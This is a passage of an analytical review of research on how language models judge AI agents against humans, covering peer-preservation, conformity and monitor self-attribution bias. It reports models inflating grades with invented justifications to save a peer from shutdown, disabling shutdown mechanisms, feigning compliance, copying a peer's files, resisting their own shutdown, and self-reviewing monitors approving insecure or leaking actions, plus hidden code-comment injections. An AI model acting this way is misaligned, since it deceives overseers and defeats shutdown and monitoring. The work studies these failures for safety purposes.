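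*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) used a case closer to workplace misconduct. In one version, an assistant deliberately installs malicious software on company equipment so that the damage will excuse its late work, and colleagues get into trouble. In another, the assistant installs ordinary software and nothing bad happens. The researchers asked how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things, rather than asking about blame, and averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

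In the second of the two experiments, sabotage raised the scores people gave the AI and the human by nearly the same amount, 2.79 and 2.88 points. The saboteur scored lower when described as an AI than when described as a human (5.17 against 5.58), but the AI also scored lower in the harmless version (2.38 against 2.70). Without the harmless version, researchers could have mistaken a general expectation that AI behaves well for leniency about sabotage. The first experiment is harder to use because the text reports that sabotage raised the chatbot's score more than the human's, while the printed averages show the opposite.

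People don't consistently judge machines more leniently than humans about money either. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum with another. People rated 8 of the 11 possible splits as less appropriate when a language model chose them than when a human did, especially the selfish ones. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people punished selfish decisions equally whether an AI or a human had advised them, although they held human advisers more responsible than AI ones. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a human and an AI shared responsibility, people shifted it toward the human.

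Each vignette therefore needs its own human ratings as the standard, because the gap between how people judge a driverless car and a human driver can't be used for an AI agent that leaks a file.

### Leniency toward everyone

A model that is lenient towards an AI agent may also be lenient towards humans. *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025) tested five models on 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers decide whether they behaved badly. The models' majority vote cleared 36.0% of the people readers had faulted, but faulted only 9.9% of those readers had cleared. This gap suggests leniency, because confusion about the cases would probably have produced closer rates.

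Not every model was lenient. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with readers on 51% of the people the readers faulted and 89% of those they cleared. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed on 74% and 75%, so it disagreed with readers at about the same rate in each direction. Li and colleagues treat the readers' verdicts as majority opinion, not moral truth, and the forum's users are mostly Western.

DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 excused far more of the faulted behaviour when they read the posts in Chinese, though DeepSeek had also translated them. This is a reason to be cautious about the third driverless-car study, because its participants were Chinese but the researchers prompted the models in English.

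Whether models seem as strict as people may also depend on how a study measures blame. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 19 model configurations cases about patients whose habits, such as heavy drinking, had contributed to kidney disease. Models and people gave almost identical average ratings of the patients' responsibility for their behaviour (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). But models were much less willing than people to call it a patient's own fault when the kidney went to someone else. When asked who should get the kidney, 68% of people chose the patient without the harmful habit. Models that reasoned before answering chose that patient 9% of the time and the others 25%, and most models preferred to decide at random. A model could therefore seem as strict as people in a study of responsibility but far more lenient in a study of fault.

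Hosseini and colleagues also varied whether the patients had access to information about the health risks. The models assigned much less responsibility and fault to patients without access, while people's ratings hardly changed. If a vignette leaves it unclear what an AI agent knew, a model may rate the agent as if it did not know and blame it less, and the same vagueness would affect people's ratings much less. This could produce a negative double difference without any preference for AI.

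In some versions, an AI agent or another person had falsely reassured the patient. The models' ratings were almost the same in both cases. But the models rated the patient's responsibility, not the adviser's, so the ratings do not show whether models would blame an AI less than a human for misleading someone.

Models may also assume better motives than people do. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, had five models and two groups of people judge a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or stayed silent. The models mostly agreed with people that reporting the fraud showed better character, but on a six-point scale they rated the doctor's wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, and hostile motives 1.07 points lower. The doctor was human, so this tendency does not depend on the actor being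 an AI. It could still affect judgments of AI agents, because a model that assumes good motives will more easily accept that a leak was a well-meant mistake.

In other tasks, models are stricter than people. *Outraged AI* (2025) gave four models and a group of people the chance to punish unfair divisions of money at a cost. The models punished more often than people did, and did so heavily once the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14. Researchers therefore have to measure a model's general leniency with a human actor in the same vignette, rather than measure it in one task and subtract it in another.

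### The missing test of misconduct

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked current models to judge an AI agent and an employee for the same deception, data leak or breach of rules, so the claim that models excuse misconduct more readily in AI than in people is little tested. The driverless-car studies mostly suggest that models blame AI more than people, but they concern accidents and obsolete models. Findings that models rate their own actions more mildly, or inflate the scores of a peer that faces shutdown, concern special situations and do not adequately test the claim either.

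The test would take little new work, because the sabotage and bank-hacking vignettes already exist in human and AI versions, with ratings from hundreds of people. Running current models on the hacking vignettes would immediately give a double difference for blame. The sabotage vignettes would first need new human ratings, because the original questions were about the assistant's character.

A study would need to handle some details more carefully than earlier work has. The vignettes should state what the actor knew and whether it could have refused. If the question about the AI mentions its developer, the one about the employee should mention the employer. The judge should also answer separate questions about how wrong the act was, how much blame the actor deserves and whether someone should have stopped it.

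The test would also need many people. Ratings in the third driverless-car study had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. With that much variation, researchers would need roughly 400 people for each version, about three times as many as that study had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a double difference of half a point. Extra conversations with the model would not make up for too few human raters or vignettes.

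### When a different standard is justified

Even if the test found that models blame AI agents less, the models might be right to do so. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* uses Malle and colleagues' account, in which blame depends on whether the actor caused the harm and did so intentionally. If the harm was unintentional, blame depends on whether the actor had a duty to prevent it and was able to. An AI agent and an employee can cause the same harm in the same way but differ in intention, duty or ability to prevent it.

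*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two positions on whether AI systems can be moral agents. On one view, a system can qualify if its organisation is complex enough to support capacities such as rationality and normative judgment. On the other, current systems do not qualify because they lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. Someone who holds the second view should give an AI agent no moral blame, and may blame its developer or user instead. A judge that applies this view consistently should also give the agent no moral credit when it behaves well, so withholding blame while still giving credit would be favouritism.

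People blamed an AI hacker 26 points less when it followed an order than when it chose the crime itself (a drop from 74 to 47), but they blamed a human hacker only 7 points less. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people saw the AI as less free to disobey, whereas a human who complies may share the intention behind the order. This makes sense for a tool that executes any command, but it is a weaker excuse for a model trained to refuse harmful requests, as commercial models now are. The researchers propose comparing AI with others who have limited autonomy, such as minors. If people excuse a child who follows an order as readily as they excuse an AI, their leniency depends on how much control the actor has, not on whether it is a machine.

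Differences in duty and ability can justify judging machines more strictly than people. Chu and colleagues suggest that harsher judgment of driverless cars could reflect a properly higher standard for advanced technology than for biologically limited humans, reasonable doubt about an unfamiliar technology, or useful pressure to improve it, rather than mere prejudice. Braking late is harder to excuse in a car that can brake faster than any person. Likewise, breaking a rule in a policy manual is harder to excuse in an AI agent that can check the entire manual in seconds than in a new employee. But this argument supports a stricter standard only where the machine is more capable.

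*Who is responsible?* (2025) describes blame as a way to uphold moral standards and control behaviour, one that people normally have to justify with evidence. Blaming an employee may change what the employee does next, but blaming an AI agent may achieve little unless its developer responds, so it can make sense to blame the developer. The paper also warns that people can be biased when they feel less need to justify their blame, as they do with members of other groups.

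None of these reasons makes the act itself more acceptable. A leak exposes the same customers whether or not the agent that caused it had intentions. Stuart and Kneer's participants seem to have separated wrongness from blame, since they considered the pollution about as wrong whoever caused it but blamed the robot less. A model could defensibly do the same, but it would be harder to defend considering a leak less wrong because an AI caused it. That leniency would matter more in a monitor, which has to decide whether to allow an action, not how much to blame the agent.

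Researchers could test whether a model's leniency towards an AI agent rests on a good reason by removing the differences that might justify it. One version of a vignette could state that the AI agent understood the rule, expected the harm and was free to refuse. Another could give the employee the limits that supposedly excuse the AI, such as a script the employee must follow. If the gap in blame shrinks in both versions, the model is probably responding to control and knowledge. If the gap stays the same, those differences cannot explain it, although the model's blame ratings may still reflect the view that no AI can deserve blame. Its ratings of how wrong the act was would then be better evidence, because that view gives no reason to lower them.

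## Agents among other agents: whom they believe and whom they protect

Nobody appears to have run the vignette test on current models, so the nearest evidence about loyalty to AI comes from experiments that place a model among other agents. The model has to decide whose answer to believe, how to divide points or whether to give a colleague a failing grade. Several of these experiments also put people in the same position as the AI agents, which provides the comparison needed to test for in-group preference.

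### Wrong answers from AIs and from people

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a roomful of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants gave that answer too in about 32% of trials. When Abrams and colleagues added group membership to the experiment in 1990, the rate rose to 58% if the majority belonged to the participant's own group and fell to 8% if it belonged to an opposing one.

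Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a similar experiment on 12 models that anyone can download. The models answered nine sets of questions, including line lengths, school and university science, and logic puzzles. Before answering, a model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The researchers measured conformity as the share of trials in which the model switched from the answer it gave alone to the majority's.

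One sentence in the prompt told the model its group, and a label beside each reply gave that participant's group. In one version, some participants were "AI assistants like you" and the others were human. Another version divided the participants into the model's own family and GPT models. A third put the model in "Group Blue" and the other participants in blue or green, without explaining the colours. With no labels, conformity was 13.3%.

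| How the groups differed | Majority from own group | Majority from other group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 |
| Blue or green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 |

An AI majority raised conformity by about four points compared with unlabelled participants, the largest increase of the three. A human majority was the only outside group that the models did not significantly discount.

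These results are less worrying than they may sound. The increase for an AI majority was only about one point larger than the increases for a majority of the same family or colour. The last column also shows that whether a majority was AI or human affected the models less than its family or colour did. A majority lost more than twice as much influence by being green rather than blue as by being human rather than AI.

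Soffer and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the models did not discount people. One is that developers train models to defer to human input, which may offset the usual discount for outsiders. The other is that the models may have assumed the unlabelled participants were human, since the prompt described a study. In that case, the unlabelled and human majorities were the same condition, which would explain their similar rates of 13.3% and 11.8%.

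A model could also have a good reason to trust AI more than people on such questions. Models now do well on science questions and logic puzzles, so an AI label may work as evidence of accuracy. Labels that suggest reliability did affect conformity, which rose to 19.6% when the researchers described the wrong majority as "safety-aligned" and fell to 6.2% when they described it as not safety-aligned. But colour labels also changed the results, even though colour is unrelated to accuracy, so group membership must matter to some extent on its own.

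Asch also found that one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. When the majority came from a model's own group, however, a lone outsider who gave the right answer raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4% on average across the three versions. A correct ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference. The outsider's effect would be a problem wherever a person has to correct a group of AI agents, although it was smallest in the AI–human version.

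Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. Conformity to an unlabelled majority halved to 6.7%, and the labels "AI" and "human" no longer changed it significantly. Only the colours still had an effect, of one to two points. Leading commercial models usually reason before they answer, so they may show little of this bias, but the experiment did not include them. Soffer and colleagues warn that companies may still save money by choosing small models that do not reason.

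### Sharing out points

A model that follows a group's wrong answer may be loyal to that group, or may just believe that the group knows more. An allocation task avoids this ambiguity because it has no right answer. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used one that social psychologists devised to find out how little it takes to make people favour their own group.

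The researchers created 64 agents and divided them into two groups. In each trial, an agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. Columns near one end gave more to the first recipient, columns near the other end gave more to the second, and the middle columns were roughly fair. The researchers varied how many points one recipient lost for each extra point the other gained, in case agents favoured their own group only when the other recipient lost little.

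The two recipients were either both from the allocating agent's group, both from the other group, or one from each. Trials with two recipients from the same group provided the baseline, since an agent might prefer columns on the left regardless of who the recipients were. When the recipients came from different groups, the agents' choices shifted significantly toward the member of their own group, at all three levels of cost. The agents knew nothing about the recipients except their groups.

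The researchers then told the agents that the other group was entirely human. The favouritism disappeared at all three levels of cost, and the agents chose columns near the middle. Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn from human writing to favour their own group, and that a separate norm of treating people fairly restrains this tendency.

Despite the paper's title, the agents treated humans better than they treated AI agents from another group. If the agents had been loyal to AI, they would have been generous to all AI agents and favoured them when the other group was human.

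The check on favouritism depended on the agents believing that the other party was human. When they were unsure, the bias could return, and Wang and colleagues show that an attacker can bring it back by tampering with an agent's beliefs. People would then lose points because the agent had mistaken them for an AI from the other group. This is a serious weakness in an agent that deals with customers, but it is not well described as hostility to humans.

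In both the allocation and conformity experiments, models treated people differently from other outsiders. Being an AI earned a participant slightly more trust in the conformity experiments but no extra points in the allocation experiments. This would be expected if the models judged AI participants more likely to be right but no more deserving.

### Grading a colleague who faces shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) gave the model a history with other agents and the power to harm them, both of which the previous two experiments lacked. It tested eight leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, as employees of a fictional company called OpenBrain. The researchers gave the model under test, which they call the critic, an ordinary task that would lead to another AI agent's shutdown if the critic did it properly. They call a critic's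 attempts to prevent the shutdown against its instructions peer-preservation.

The grading tasks are the most relevant to models used as judges. A follow-up by the same group, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes them. In one task, the critic reads a year of revenue and cost figures for the peer and grades it from A to C. The peer has made a loss, so it should get a C, which means it will be shut down.

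In another, the critic scores 20 of the peer's answers, and company policy requires shutting down any agent whose average falls below a threshold. One set of answers covers mathematics, general knowledge and science, where each mark is either right or wrong. The threshold for this set is 80%. A second set consists of word associations that the critic scores for creativity, which leaves more room for honest disagreement. A third set uses text about the colour red as a harmless stand-in for harmful content. The researchers designed all three so that an accurate critic would fail the peer.

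The critic learns about the peer from a memory file that summarises 47 rounds of games between them. In a typical game, one player sends some of its money to the other, the amount triples, and the other decides how much to return. A good peer has sent 80% to 90% of its money and earned a trust score of 9.5 out of 10. A neutral peer scores 5.2, and a bad peer, which kept nearly everything, scores 2.1. The researchers chose games because games have nothing to do with the quality of the peer's work.

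A critic might pass a failing peer through carelessness or general generosity. The researchers therefore ran a baseline in which nobody mentioned a shutdown policy, and calculated

inflation = share of runs with an inflated grade under the shutdown policy − share with an inflated grade in the baseline

Suppose a critic passes the failing peer in 40 of 100 runs when it knows about the policy and in 12 of 100 when it doesn't. Its inflation is 28 percentage points, because the 12 passes it would have given anyway don't count as protection.

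This baseline is well chosen, but the policy also tells the critic the pass mark. If the baseline omits it, some of the difference could come from the critic moving its scores toward a number it has just read. A version with the same pass mark but a trivial consequence, such as a note in the company newsletter, would show whether this happens. The comparison between good and bad peers avoids this problem because the critic sees the same pass mark in both cases.

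All eight models protected peers in some way, even peers they recognised as uncooperative, though they protected cooperative ones more strongly. In other scenarios, models disabled shutdown mechanisms, feigned compliance or copied a peer's files to another server. The highest rate, 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash with a cooperative peer, is for disabling a shutdown mechanism, not for inflating grades.

The models' notes suggest that at least some of the inflation was deliberate. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Gemini 3 Pro recognised that answers were wrong but invented technical reasons to mark them correct, because it had worked out that this would lift its peer above the threshold. Gemini 3 Flash weighed scoring accurately against protecting its partner.

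Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to the peer's shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. A company would notice such a refusal but could easily miss an inflated grade.

### The same test with a human employee

Every colleague in Potter et al.'s original experiments was an AI, so the experiments could not show whether critics protect AI agents in particular or colleagues of any kind. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Kahn in April 2026 that her team had not yet studied whether models would scheme to save human employees from being fired.

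A separate team has since repeated the experiments on five of the eight models, then replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would dismiss after a low score. The employee and the AI peer had the same history of cooperation with the critic. Across the four models in this comparison, protection of the employee did not differ significantly from protection of the AI.

The critics noticed the change. The team had another model read the critics' reports and decide whether each concerned a person or an AI system. The model identified a person in at least 99.8% of the runs with a human employee and an AI system in at least 95.7% of the others. The results were therefore similar for some reason other than critics treating the human employee as an AI.

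This is the most direct evidence available on whether models protect AI agents because they are AI, but it is not precise. The team reports 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and peer history in the text, but 100 in a table of settings. The text uses 50 more than once, so that is probably the correct figure. With 50 runs each, two rates near 50% must differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, compared with about 14 points for 100 runs. Combining scenarios lowers this threshold, so a large preference for AI is unlikely, but the study could have missed a modest one.

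Shutdown and dismissal are also different harms. An employee can find another job, while an agent whose files the company deletes is gone. But most people would say an employee's livelihood matters more than a program. A critic could weigh both and reach similar rates for an AI and a person by coincidence. We also learn little from the comparison about behaviour such as copying a peer's files, which has no obvious equivalent for an employee.

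The replication confirmed that critics protect cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the original ones, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter and colleagues told the replication team that they also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged set-up. Google may have changed the model behind the service, so published rates for commercial models can go out of date within months.

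The team also examined where the behaviour comes from. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models tended to protect peers less, though not at every increase in size. In OLMo 3 7B, a small model whose developers publish versions from several stages of training, the combined rate of the four kinds of protective behaviour stayed between 15% and 18% throughout, but copying the peer's files became rarer and feigned compliance became more common. One small model is weak evidence about training in general, but the result suggests that testing for only one kind of misbehaviour can be misleading.

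As in the original work, GPT-4.1 mini extracted the grades and identified refusals, and the team checked only 50 of its scores by hand. They did not investigate why the models protected anyone.

Potter and colleagues compare AI peers with humans differently in *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*. A model clearing a server has space to save either an AI peer's files or a human partner's, but not both. The peer and the human each have a trust score of 9.5. The human's files contain research data in one version and visa, tax and benefits documents in the others.

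A forced choice shows which loss a model would rather avoid, but not how much it favours AI, because the losses are so unequal. The peer would cease to exist, while the human would lose some important documents. A model might save the peer because that loss is greater, or save the human's documents because it follows a rule that people come first. In some runs, models avoided the choice by moving other company files to make room for both, which looks more like an attempt to prevent both losses than like taking sides.

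### Doubts about shutdown experiments

The peer-preservation studies follow earlier experiments in which models resisted their own shutdown, and researchers disagree about what those experiments show. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a test environment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had interfered with a shutdown. The model's reasoning showed that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

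Other models may be harder to correct, but their behaviour also depends on wording. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some of which sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a simple task. Their behaviour varied with the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown. Models also obeyed this instruction less often when it came in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it came from the user.

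According to Kahn, Google DeepMind researchers found in March 2026 that the blackmail and sabotage previously reported in models facing shutdown depended largely on prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Real business prompts hardly ever contain that language, and without it the risk fell to almost nothing.

This criticism applies less clearly to the grading tasks. A model can't finish its work if it is shut down, so a prompt that stresses the work gives it a reason to resist. A critic's task is to grade its peer accurately, even when that leads to the peer's shutdown, so stressing the task should make the critic more honest. Song also told Kahn that her team's prompts did not emphasise the importance of the assigned task.

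The prompts weren't entirely neutral, though. The standard version told critics to make a plan, take as long as they needed and keep working without asking permission. These instructions encourage independent action, although they don't mention protecting anyone. The follow-up also includes a version without them, to check whether the behaviour depends on them.

### Why a model might protect a colleague

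Song told Kahn that her team does not know what causes peer-preservation. Their possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, a concept of harm that safety training has made too broad, and a genuine motive to preserve other models.

Loyalty to AI has the least support of the explanations. A critic loyal to AI would protect an AI peer more than an employee with the same record, but the replication found no sign of this. Agents loyal to AI would also have favoured AI recipients over human ones in the allocation task, and they did not. Only the conformity experiment found a difference consistent with loyalty. That difference was a few points, shrank once the models reasoned, and may reflect trust in AI's accuracy instead.

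Loyalty to a narrower group is harder to rule out. Models favoured their own group in both the conformity and the allocation experiments, even when the groups were meaningless. Soffer and colleagues also cite an investigation into a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had begun to call themselves "the swarm" or "the collective" and put strong pressure on one another to conform. The group included no people, so we can't tell from the incident whether the agents united because they were all AI or because they were working on the same thing.

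In the grading tasks, the critic and its peer normally came from the same model family, with names such as "Gemini Agent 1" and "Gemini Agent 2". Loyalty to its own family could therefore have explained why the critic protected its peer, but the employee, who belongs to no model family, received similar protection.

Reluctance to harm any colleague fits the evidence better. It explains why models treat people and AI agents alike, why they protect even uncooperative peers to some extent, and why Claude Haiku objected in moral terms. Training could easily produce such reluctance, because developers teach models to avoid harming others, and a model may apply the lesson to software as well as to people. Kahn adds that Anthropic promises, in its written principles for Claude, to try to preserve the weights (the numbers that define a model) of its retired models, which might suggest to Claude that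 deleting a model is serious.

The models may instead be responding to cues in the scenario. A critic has only a few documents to read, and one of them describes a warm relationship that is irrelevant to its task. Because such a detail would matter in a story, a model trained on human writing might infer that it should act as a loyal friend, even if it has no general reluctance to harm colleagues. The replication's human comparison cannot rule this out, because the employee had the same kind of history as the AI peer, so both explanations predict that the models would protect the two equally.

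Kimi K2.5's reasoning does not settle the question either. According to the replication team's classifier, the model recognised the conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead in 99% of the runs where it misbehaved. It could have done this because it was reluctant, or because it was playing a reluctant colleague in a story.

The best clue so far is how the models treated uncooperative peers. All the models protected such peers to some degree, even though a history of selfishness gives a model no cue to act as a loyal friend. This favours reluctance to cause harm as part of the explanation, though either that reluctance or following the story could explain why the models protected cooperative peers more. A more informative test would give a critic a warm relationship with an agent it is not grading, and none with the agent that faces shutdown. A general reluctance to cause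 harm should still raise the grade, while a critic that merely follows the story would have no reason to raise it.

The explanation may also differ between models. In the replication's tests of whether critics would copy a peer's files, greater reasoning effort made Gemini 3 Flash more protective and GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. Longer reasoning may lead one model to justify saving the peer and another to conclude that nobody asked it to.

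## Monitors reviewing actions they have just taken themselves

The critics in the peer-preservation experiments had a reason to be lenient, because an honest grade would have led to another agent being shut down. A monitor can also be lenient when nothing depends on its verdict, simply because the conversation presents the action under review as its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), working at Anthropic and the research training programme MATS, named this effect in *Self-Attribution Bias*.

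Models often review their own work. Coding agents check their changes before a developer accepts them, and assistants judge whether their proposed actions are safe. The easiest way to get such a review is to ask the agent a follow-up question, which also saves money because the model has already processed the conversation.

### Three ways to present the same action

A conversation with a language model alternates between user turns and assistant turns, and hidden markers label each turn for the model. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same action, such as a patch (a proposed change to a program's code), in three formats.

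In the baseline format, the patch appears in the user's message in a fresh conversation, and the user asks for a rating. In the previous-turn format, the patch appears in an assistant turn, as if the model had just written it, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the user asks for a patch and a rating together, and the model gives both in one reply. The bias is the change in the rating:

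shift = rating when the action is in an assistant turn − rating in a fresh conversation

A positive shift in a correctness rating, or a negative shift in a risk rating, means that the model judges the action more generously when the action seems to be its own.

The researchers also varied who had really produced the action. A model rates its own output in on-policy review, and output from another model or a person in off-policy review. The researchers can still make off-policy output look like the model's own by inserting it into an assistant turn.

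### Faulty and insecure code

The coding experiments used SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, each with automated tests that show whether a patch works. Khullar and colleagues chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that many of the patches would be faulty. Each model wrote a patch in a single attempt and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale.

A good monitor should rate working patches above faulty ones. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format.

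GPT-5 raised its ratings of faulty patches more than its ratings of working ones, which makes the two kinds of patch harder to tell apart. If it had raised all its ratings equally, the AUROC would not have changed, and a higher pass mark would have corrected for the increase.

The 0.99 is surprisingly high for a model that could not run the code. A commenter on the researchers' online summary, also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*, noticed that almost all the models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5 nano, even in fresh conversations, and wondered whether the ratings were very informative. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the 0.99, because monitors that separate working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly should normally favour the stronger programmer.

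For the security tests, the researchers hid instructions in code comments made to look as if they came from the project's maintainers. The instructions encouraged unsafe practices, such as building database queries in a way that lets an attacker insert commands. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed the instructions and created a vulnerability. They then asked for a risk rating and a decision on whether to approve the patch.

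Models rated these patches as less risky when the patches appeared to be their own. In one setting, the monitor was also five times as likely to approve such a patch as one shown in a fresh conversation. Every patch in this test contained a vulnerability, so every approval was a mistake.

### Phishing links and leaked documents

The computer-use tests covered 200 situations, half of which involved phishing or scam emails. The others included malware pop-ups, fake technical support and some legitimate notifications. The researchers supplied the actions, so the review was off-policy.

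An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), gives average risk ratings, from 0 to 100, for 65 high-risk situations. The table shows what would happen to an action with the average rating in each format if a company blocked every action rated 70 or more.

| Format | Average risk rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 82 | Block |
| Previous turn | 61 | Approve |
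| Same turn | 66 | Approve |

The action is equally dangerous in all three rows, and the researchers say the model has the same information about it in each. The earlier version's text describes the effect as strongest in the same-turn format, but these averages drop more in the previous-turn format. In GPT-5's code reviews, the same-turn format had the larger effect, so neither format is consistently worse.

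Two features of the design may affect the size of the drop. The researchers left out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, or chose a safer one, so the models that objected most strongly do not count toward the average. Also, in the baseline the model rates an action it might take, while in the other formats it rates one it has supposedly taken already. A model might rate a completed action differently even if someone else had taken it.

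The tests on information leaks were on-policy, meaning that the model rated actions it had generated itself. The model worked as an email assistant for a company that was threatening to replace it, and it could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak as 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation but 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were infrequent, but 5 to 10 times as common as the opposite. A monitor that made this error would approve a serious leak at any sensible risk threshold.

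### Which models showed the bias

Khullar and colleagues say they tested ten models but list eleven: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. GPT-4o is missing from their ranking, so they probably meant the other ten. The newest models were released in August 2025. Every model showed the bias in some settings but not all.

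The ranking covers only a side task, in which models rated the harmfulness of essays. It lists Claude 3.5 Haiku as the most lenient toward itself, at a shift of +0.74 points out of 10, and Gemma 3 27B as the most self-critical, at −2.42.

This order may be reversed. If the numbers are changes in the harmfulness rating, a negative number means the model judged its own essay more leniently. Seven of the ten numbers are negative, and the researchers report that models generally rated essays as less harmful when the essays seemed to be their own. They also report that ratings tended to shift more for smaller models and models that anyone can download. Both findings fit better if Gemma was the most lenient and Claude 3.5 Haiku the most self-critical, so the ranking does not show which model has the strongest bias.

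### Why stored examples understate the bias

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples from other models or people. In the code tests, this would have hidden most of the problem. Monitors usually rated another model's patch about the same whether it was placed in the assistant turn or shown in a fresh conversation. The large shifts occurred mainly when a model reviewed a patch it had written itself.

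Suppose a developer tests a monitor on stored patches, finds that it rates few faulty ones 7 or higher, and makes 7 the pass mark. In use, the monitor reviews its own patches and rates the faulty ones two points too high. Faulty patches that deserve a 5 or 6 now pass, and the developer could not have predicted this from the original test.

Khullar and colleagues illustrate this with an AUROC of 0.99 for off-policy review in both assistant-turn formats, compared with 0.92 and 0.89 on-policy. The monitor is Claude Sonnet 4 in the text, but according to the plot's caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches on-policy and Claude rated the same patches off-policy. If the caption is right, some of the gap could come from differences between the two monitors. The comparisons across all pairs of models are better evidence because they show how each monitor rates both its own patches and those of other models.

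A model may not accept text inserted into its earlier turns as its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by asking eight models whether someone has tampered with those turns. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that language models recognise and react to their own generations after the training that turns them into assistants. A stored example placed in an assistant turn might therefore fail to produce the bias because the model can tell it came from elsewhere.

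Even the on-policy tests were slightly artificial, because the same-turn format used patches written by a model that had not also been asked to rate them. The researchers think this may have made the bias smaller than it would be in real use.

### Labels, reasoning and simpler tasks

Telling a model that it wrote the patch was not enough to produce the bias. In fresh conversations, the researchers described the same insecure patch as the model's own, described it as another model's, or named no author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10 across these conditions. This is compatible with the explicit-label experiments on story selections and research proposals, where the phrase "your own" also had a small effect relative to the scale.

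Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer about the risk of insecure code did not consistently change the bias either, though the bias sometimes weakened. The researchers suggest that it may have weakened because the model no longer sees the reasoning behind its earlier answer, which makes that answer seem less like its own.

The bias also appeared in simpler tasks, though less consistently. According to a table in the earlier version, models rated essays as less harmful in 57% of cases when the essays appeared in a previous turn, and as more harmful in 15%. In the text, the first figure is only about a third. When models answered open questions, they raised the correctness rating of their own answer in 34% of cases and lowered it in 16%, with an average increase of almost one point out of 10.

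One test gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that had no correct answer. The models became highly confident in an option after choosing it. Their confidence could not have come from recognising a correct answer, so it looks like an effect of having made the choice.

### Other tests of the same formats

No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments on current models, but Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used a similar design. Tsui placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and then let the model continue. The measure was

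blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the model's turn ÷ accuracy after the same mistake in the user's turn)

Across 14 models without extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of mistakes in the user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same mistakes in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot of 41.4%.

Nobody asked these models to check anything, however. A model continuing its own reply may leave a mistake that it would correct if someone asked for a review. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge needed to correct it. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show an assistant correcting itself unless they come from reasoning models.

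*Cross-Context Review* (Song Tae-Eun, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6's reviews in the same conversation with its reviews in a fresh one. The model reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors the model found with the share of its findings that were real. The fresh review scored 28.6% and the same-conversation review 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures exclude one run that Song could not verify, and including it would have made the difference significant.

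The errors in Song's test were planted in material that Claude had originally written without them, so Claude was reviewing mistakes from another source. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of test would show little bias, so the apparent contradiction with Song's result may not be real.

### Commitment and recognition

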